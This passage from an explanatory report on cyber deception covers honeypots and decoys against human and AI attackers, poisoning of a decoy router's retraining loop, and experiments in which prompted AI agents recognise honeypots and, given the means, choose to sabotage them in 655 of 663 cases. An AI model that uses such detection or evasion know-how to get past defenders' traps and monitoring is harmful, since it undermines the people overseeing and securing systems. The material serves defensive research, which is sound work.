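where *m* is the number of features, *ρ* is the smallest chance that any machine is chosen, and *α* depends on how the defender varies the features and can be as low as 1. The learned attractiveness of each machine is then within a factor of about 1 + 3*ε* of the truth. With five features, *ρ* = 0.1 and *ε* = 0.1, the limit is 0.0005, or one false attack in 2,000. Learning may well survive more than that in practice, but attackers who can send thousands of requests could easily exceed the limit.

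The same concern applies to HoneyRoute's retraining loop, which trains the next version of the router on trapped conversations. Jin did not test the loop against attackers who try to mislead it, so the risks described here are inferences from the theory and the system's design.

Attackers could teach the router to divert honest customers. An attacker who knows that an account has been diverted could use it to ask ordinary questions about, say, medical software. If the loop treats everything in a diverted conversation as an attack, the next router would divert more real customers who ask about medical software. The provider might then have to raise its thresholds, which would let more attacks through.

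Attackers could also get their own requests treated as harmless. Jin added a classifier to protect honest security questions, and it can stop a diversion when the router's score is between 0.5 and 0.8. The classifier learned from 37 legitimate questions. If an attacker managed to add four disguised requests to them, those would make up about 10 percent of the group, and similar requests with borderline scores might then reach the real model.

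Attackers could also mislead the provider about what they want. A distiller might use throwaway accounts to send crude requests for malware, so that the provider spends its time on malware while the distiller collects answers through other accounts. In the model by Gan and colleagues, the attacker has to act consistently with its lie, which limits how much it can gain from lying. At an API, the attacker can lie with one set of accounts and attack with another, so this requirement probably limits the attacker less than the model assumes.

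HoneyRoute requires new routers to meet a separate minimum standard for each kind of attack, which gives some protection. In Jin's test, accuracy on 103 held-out requests stayed the same over three daily versions. A test set of that size would reveal a general decline in a router's accuracy, but it would probably miss a decline on a single narrow kind of request, which is what a careful attacker would aim for.

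A provider could make poisoning harder by limiting how many training examples any one account or group of similar accounts can contribute. It could also have people check a sample of the labels, and test each new router on a large private set of honest requests that no outsider has influenced. Finally, it could decide in advance how far one round of retraining may move the thresholds. The router would then adapt more slowly to real changes in the attacks, but an attacker would have to keep up the deception for longer to gain anything.

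## What happens when attackers expect decoys?

Real attackers have reason to expect decoys, but many trials use attackers who don't. *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) cites a census of roughly 150,000 industrial control systems that anyone can reach over the internet, in which about one in five is a honeypot or otherwise looks wrong. Attackers who suspect decoys may hesitate over real targets too, which helps the defender, but they have much less to worry about if they can recognise the decoys.

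### Warning human attackers

*The Tularosa Study*, by Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues, describes the largest experiment with human attackers. The researchers recruited more than 130 professional red-teamers, whom organisations pay to attack their networks and report the weaknesses. Each spent a day attacking a separate copy of a simulated network with 50 real machines. Some copies also contained 50 decoys, which looked real in a scan but couldn't be broken into. Some participants' instructions included the line "There may be deception on the network." The researchers varied the decoys and the warning separately, so one group was warned about decoys that weren't there.

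*Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analysed results for 123 participants. The table gives averages per person, except in the first and last rows. EternalBlue is a well-known Windows flaw that several of the machines had.

| | No decoys, no warning | No decoys, warning | Decoys, no warning | Decoys and warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
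| Participants | 35 | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| Successful exploits they reported | 8.4 | 4.8 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Alerts for EternalBlue attacks on real machines | 3.87 | 3.82 | 2.90 | 0.87 |
| Minutes until they first touched a decoy | – | – | 20.6 | 11.7 |
| Alerts from decoys | – | – | 12,090 | 19,668 |
| Participants who tried to log in to a decoy | – | – | 22 | 11 |

Most of the reduction in successful exploits came from the decoys. Without a warning, they cut the number from 8.4 to 2.3, and adding the warning only lowered it to 1.9. The warning without decoys had no statistically significant effect on any measure, although that group had 4.8 successful exploits, compared with 8.4 for the group with neither. Some people who were warned but faced no decoys blamed their failures on decoys anyway. One wrote that the network "was filled with deception" and had used up most of the day.

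The warning changed how people attacked when decoys were present. Warned participants touched a decoy nine minutes sooner and set off 63 percent more alerts, but only half as many of them tried to log in to one. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues think the vague warning sent people looking for the deception. In an earlier pilot, the warning specifically mentioned decoy systems, and participants started more slowly.

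The warning did not help anyone avoid detection. Every participant who faced decoys set off an alert before reporting a successful exploit on a real machine. Only one person correctly identified any decoys, and that person also mistook several real machines for fakes.

These results probably understate what a careful attacker could do. More than half of the participants said that such a job normally takes them a week or more, but the experiment gave them one day. They also had nothing to lose by touching a trap. The paper leaves out comparisons that were not statistically significant, so it is hard to tell how many measures showed no effect. But the decoys were basic, and better ones might have worked better.

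### Warning AI agents

Tracebit repeated the Tularosa study with ten AI models in its cloud test account. It reports that agents warned about possible deception were significantly less likely to reach the worst outcomes. hrbrmstr describes the fall in success as sharp, with a big drop for Claude Opus 4.7.

*Honeyquest for LLMs* seems to contradict this, since the models it tested attacked most decoys even though the questionnaire included an instruction to look for traps. According to hrbrmstr, the Horizon3.ai team acknowledges the conflict and says it needs a dedicated follow-up. The cause might be the test environment, the prompts, the kinds of deception or something else.

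The prompts are probably the best explanation for the difference between the two results. Every model in the questionnaire read the same prompt, which mentioned traps, so there was no unwarned group to compare with. Without that warning, the models might have attacked even more decoys. A warned model can still attack most decoys while doing less damage than an unwarned one, so the two results don't really conflict.

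The environment may also matter, since a live agent that suspects a trap can stop or spend its time elsewhere. But the environment can't be the whole explanation, because Cordeiro and colleagues also found an effect with a questionnaire. They asked AI agents what they would do next with each service on a network, and asked again after telling them that honeypots were present. After the warning, agents that knew nothing about the signs of a honeypot changed 23 percent of their decisions to attack (183 of 795) to decisions to avoid the target. That count includes real services as well as honeypots, so a warning may protect both.

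Defenders write much of what an agent reads once it is inside, so they may be able to use this effect, although Tracebit doubts it because they don't write the attacker's prompt. The fake security report in Tracebit's October study warned agents in this way and stopped four models almost completely. But that report named specific targets, and a general notice on a login page might be much less effective. The person running the agent could also tell it to ignore such notices.

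### Agents that know the signs

Cordeiro and colleagues tested what happens when attackers know how to recognise decoys, as well as that decoys may exist. They ran Rouxii, their AI-driven hacking system, on three openly available models (DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6). The agents examined eleven arrangements of honeypots and real services, twelve times each. In one version of the test, they saw only the raw results of their checks. In the other, which was otherwise identical, the prompt also explained which results were known signs of a honeypot.

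| | Without the explanation | With the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Honeypots correctly identified | 19% (189 of 1,008) | 97% (979 of 1,008) |
| Of these, fake remote-login servers | 68% | 98% |
| Of these, fake industrial equipment | 11% | 97% |
| Real server wrongly called a honeypot | 4.9% (7 of 142) | 0.7% (1 of 142) |

The evidence was nearly identical in both versions. At least one known sign appeared in more than 99 percent of cases, but the models usually failed to interpret it correctly without help. They did much better on remote-login servers, probably because their training data contains more about those servers.

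The result is a serious warning about popular decoys, but weaker evidence about decoys in general. All the honeypots came from three open-source programs, and researchers had already published ways to recognise them. The prompt also gave the models a rule for deciding which systems were honeypots. Decoys that a company builds itself won't have published detection methods, at least until someone studies them.

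The low false-alarm rate is also less certain than it looks. With 1 error in 142 cases, the true rate could be almost 4 percent, and all 142 cases involved the same kind of real server. The test included no real industrial equipment, so it didn't measure how often the agents would mistake such equipment for a honeypot.

People could recognise honeypots from outside long before AI agents existed. By 2018, researchers had exposed 7,605 honeypots, which between them ran nine different programs. Cordeiro and colleagues recount that 27 percent of these had not been updated for at least 31 months. Using knowledge of how to recognise honeypots once took a specialist, but an attacker can now put that knowledge in a prompt.

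Honeypots can also become targets once attackers recognise them. When Cordeiro and colleagues gave the agents ways to sabotage the honeypots, the agents with the explanation chose to do so in 655 of 663 cases. Sabotage attempts succeeded 67 percent of the time overall. The researchers reported the flaws before publication, and the maintainers of one of the three programs have since fixed its main problem.

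### When should an attacker give up on a target?

Even an attacker who can't identify every honeypot in advance can limit the time wasted on them. Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots*, studied an AI agent with a fixed budget for running its model. The agent first rejects machines that look clearly fake. It ranks the rest by how likely they are to be genuine and how serious their vulnerabilities are, and lowers the rank of any it has already spent a lot on. Once inside a machine, it checks again and leaves if it suspects a honeypot.

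In the Tularosa study, participants who weren't warned about the decoys they faced got 3,015 failure messages from the EternalBlue exploit, nearly three times as many as any other group. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues suggest that these participants blamed themselves or their tools and kept trying.

Xie and colleagues tested their policy on 8 honeypots and 12 vulnerable real machines. They found that it let the agent use its budget effectively to break into real ones. To see how much this could matter, suppose that an agent can afford ten full attacks and that every full attack on a real machine succeeds. (The costs here are invented.) If it can't tell the machines apart, it will break into six real ones on average. If it can abandon each honeypot after spending a tenth of the usual cost, the average cost per machine is

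0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.64

The same budget then covers about 15.6 machines, of which 9.4 are real. If the attacker abandoned each honeypot halfway through, the number of real machines would rise only to 7.5, so a decoy that takes longer to recognise is more useful to the defender, even if the attacker eventually recognises it.

The test was easier for the agent than a real network would be, because all the honeypots had a restriction that none of the real machines had, and one of the agent's checks relied on that difference. Well-protected company servers often have the same restriction, so this agent might mistake the servers that hold a model's weights for honeypots and abandon them.

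### How the results compare with the theory

In the earlier example of laboratories that announce traps, an attacker gains 8 without a trap, loses 4 with one, and stays away once the chance of a trap exceeds 2/3. The people in the Tularosa study lost nothing when they touched a decoy except time. If the loss is zero, the expected gain is

8(1 − *p*)

which is positive for every *p* below 1. Theory therefore predicts that a warning won't keep such attackers away, and it didn't. A thief who risks prison or an expensive operation has more to lose, so the study can't rule out that announcements deter real attackers.

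Tracebit's agents had nothing to lose either, but the warning still reduced the damage they did. The agents may have been more cautious than a real criminal would want. If so, criminals have a reason to train or instruct their agents to take more risks, which could make a bare warning less effective.

The theory of testing fits the Rouxii results well. In Gans's problem of real and fake keys, suppose again that a real key is worth 10 to the intruder, using a fake costs 5, and two-thirds of the keys are fakes. A test that wrongly rejects 0.7 percent of real keys and misses 3 percent of fakes is worth

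10 × ⅓ × 0.993 − 5 × ⅔ × 0.03 ≈ 3.21

to the intruder, compared with 3.33 for a perfect test. With the error rates of the agents that had no explanation, it would be worth only 0.47. (The rates come from honeypot servers, so applying them to keys is only an illustration.) The explanation costs almost nothing to add to a prompt, which makes it the cheap and accurate kind of test that removes most of the benefit of bait.

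Attackers find it harder to avoid setting off a decoy's alarm than to avoid being fooled by the decoy. The agents in both *Rouxii* and the study by Xie and colleagues had to contact a honeypot before they could judge whether it was a decoy. That contact reveals little on the public internet, where strangers constantly contact every server, but inside a company's network it can set off the alarm before the agent decides. An intruder who then recognizes the decoy avoids wasted effort and false information, but has already been detected. Intruders can avoid the alarm too if they can identify a decoy from a file's name or a stolen list.

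### Should a developer tell attackers about its decoys?

Earlier researchers disagreed about whether warning attackers weakens deception. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues cite one survey that found deception much more effective when attackers don't know about it, and a theory that attackers who know about it start to see traps where there are none. Their own results support warning attackers, because warned participants who faced decoys made the least progress on several measures.

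Attackers who know only that a developer uses decoys have reason to doubt whether anything they find is real. If they also learn the details of a decoy's software, they can use them to tell decoys from real systems. A developer can therefore announce that it uses decoys and keep those details secret. Serious attackers probably expect decoys already, so the announcement reveals little to them, but it may not change what they do either.

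### Decoys that are harder to recognise

A developer should first avoid running a popular honeypot program with its default settings, and keep whatever it runs up to date. Updates remove known signs that a system is a decoy and fix flaws that an intruder could use against it. They have to be regular because researchers and attackers keep finding new signs.

Language models can help disguise decoys by producing more varied and realistic replies than a fixed script. *SoK* (Bridges, Muñoz and Henriksson, 2025) surveys how attackers detect honeypots and which of these methods a language model can and can't counter. Better replies don't help if something else gives the decoy away, such as its network connections or the age of its files. Developers should therefore test their decoys against an agent that knows the published signs of a decoy, as Cordeiro and colleagues did, rather than an agent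 that doesn't expect one.

### Real assets that look like decoys

Another option is to give real systems some of the features that attackers associate with honeypots. In the example with keys, if the intruder's test wrongly rejected half of the real keys, its value would fall from 3.21 to

10 × ⅓ × 0.5 − 5 × ⅔ × 0.03 ≈ 1.57

This helps the developer about as much as improving the fakes until half of them pass the test, which would lower its value to 1.64. It works because an attacker's false alarms protect real systems, as in Pawlick and Zhu's game.

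The disguise must not interfere with normal work. Slowing down a busy model server to make it resemble a honeypot would be expensive, but changing the identifying information an internal server returns might cost almost nothing. The developer's security staff also need to know which systems are disguised.

### Honeypots planned from real source code

A decoy designed for one application should be harder to recognise than a standard one. Roh and colleagues tested this idea in November 2026 with the system that diverts attackers to a copy of a web application. Before any attack, one AI agent reads the application's code and lists up to ten places where an attacker is likely to strike. A second agent then designs fake pages, addresses and credentials to suit the application. Planning typically cost $2.00 to $2.40 per application and took 7 to 16 minutes.

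A simple program then monitors each visitor. If a visitor touches a fake or attacks one of the listed places, the program sends all that visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the application. An attack that would have worked on the real application can still work on the copy, but it reaches nothing of value.

| Attacker and test | Broke into the real application, no defence | Broke in with the defence | Attack worked only on the copy |
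|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, 40 tasks used to develop the defence | 26 | 5 | Not recorded |
| ARTEX, the same 40 tasks (31 valid runs with the defence) | 20 | 0 | 14 |
| ARTEX, 20 new tasks | 15 | 0 | 12 |

ARTEX is an attack system that criminals and spies had used in real intrusions by late August 2026. It succeeded on none of the 30 tasks that it had won without the defence and attempted validly with it. This is encouraging, but each task was run only once, and the true rate of break-ins on those tasks could still be as high as 11.6 percent. Diverting the attacker away from the real weakness seems to matter a lot. AgentTrap, which leaves the weakness within reach and relies on the agent preferring the bait, cut attack success only from 95.8 to 79.2 percent, though in a different test.

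The attackers in this experiment were already slightly suspicious, because they were instructed, with and without the defence, to be sceptical of conveniently placed shortcuts and to check them. Avoiding the bait is not enough to escape diversion. Opus 4.8 never submitted a planted secret in 80 runs against the two versions of the defence, but the basic version still cut its break-ins from 26 to 5. In 31 valid runs on the first set of tasks, ARTEX gave itself away 17 times by attacking a listed place and 14 times by touching a fake.

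An attacker who expected decoys and explored very little would have a better chance of reaching the application's actual weakness undetected. The planning agent listed the part of the application containing that weakness in only 22 of 39 plans. In the other 17, the defence depended on the attacker touching a decoy or attacking another listed place first. Roh and colleagues didn't test attackers who had been taught to recognise deception, or compare diverting a visitor with blocking them at the same moment.

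The defence also has to identify which requests come from the same visitor. Someone who suspects they have reached a copy can return under a new identity, and the program will start over. This would be easy on a public website but harder on an AI laboratory's internal systems if every request needs a personal login, because the intruder would have to steal another account each time.
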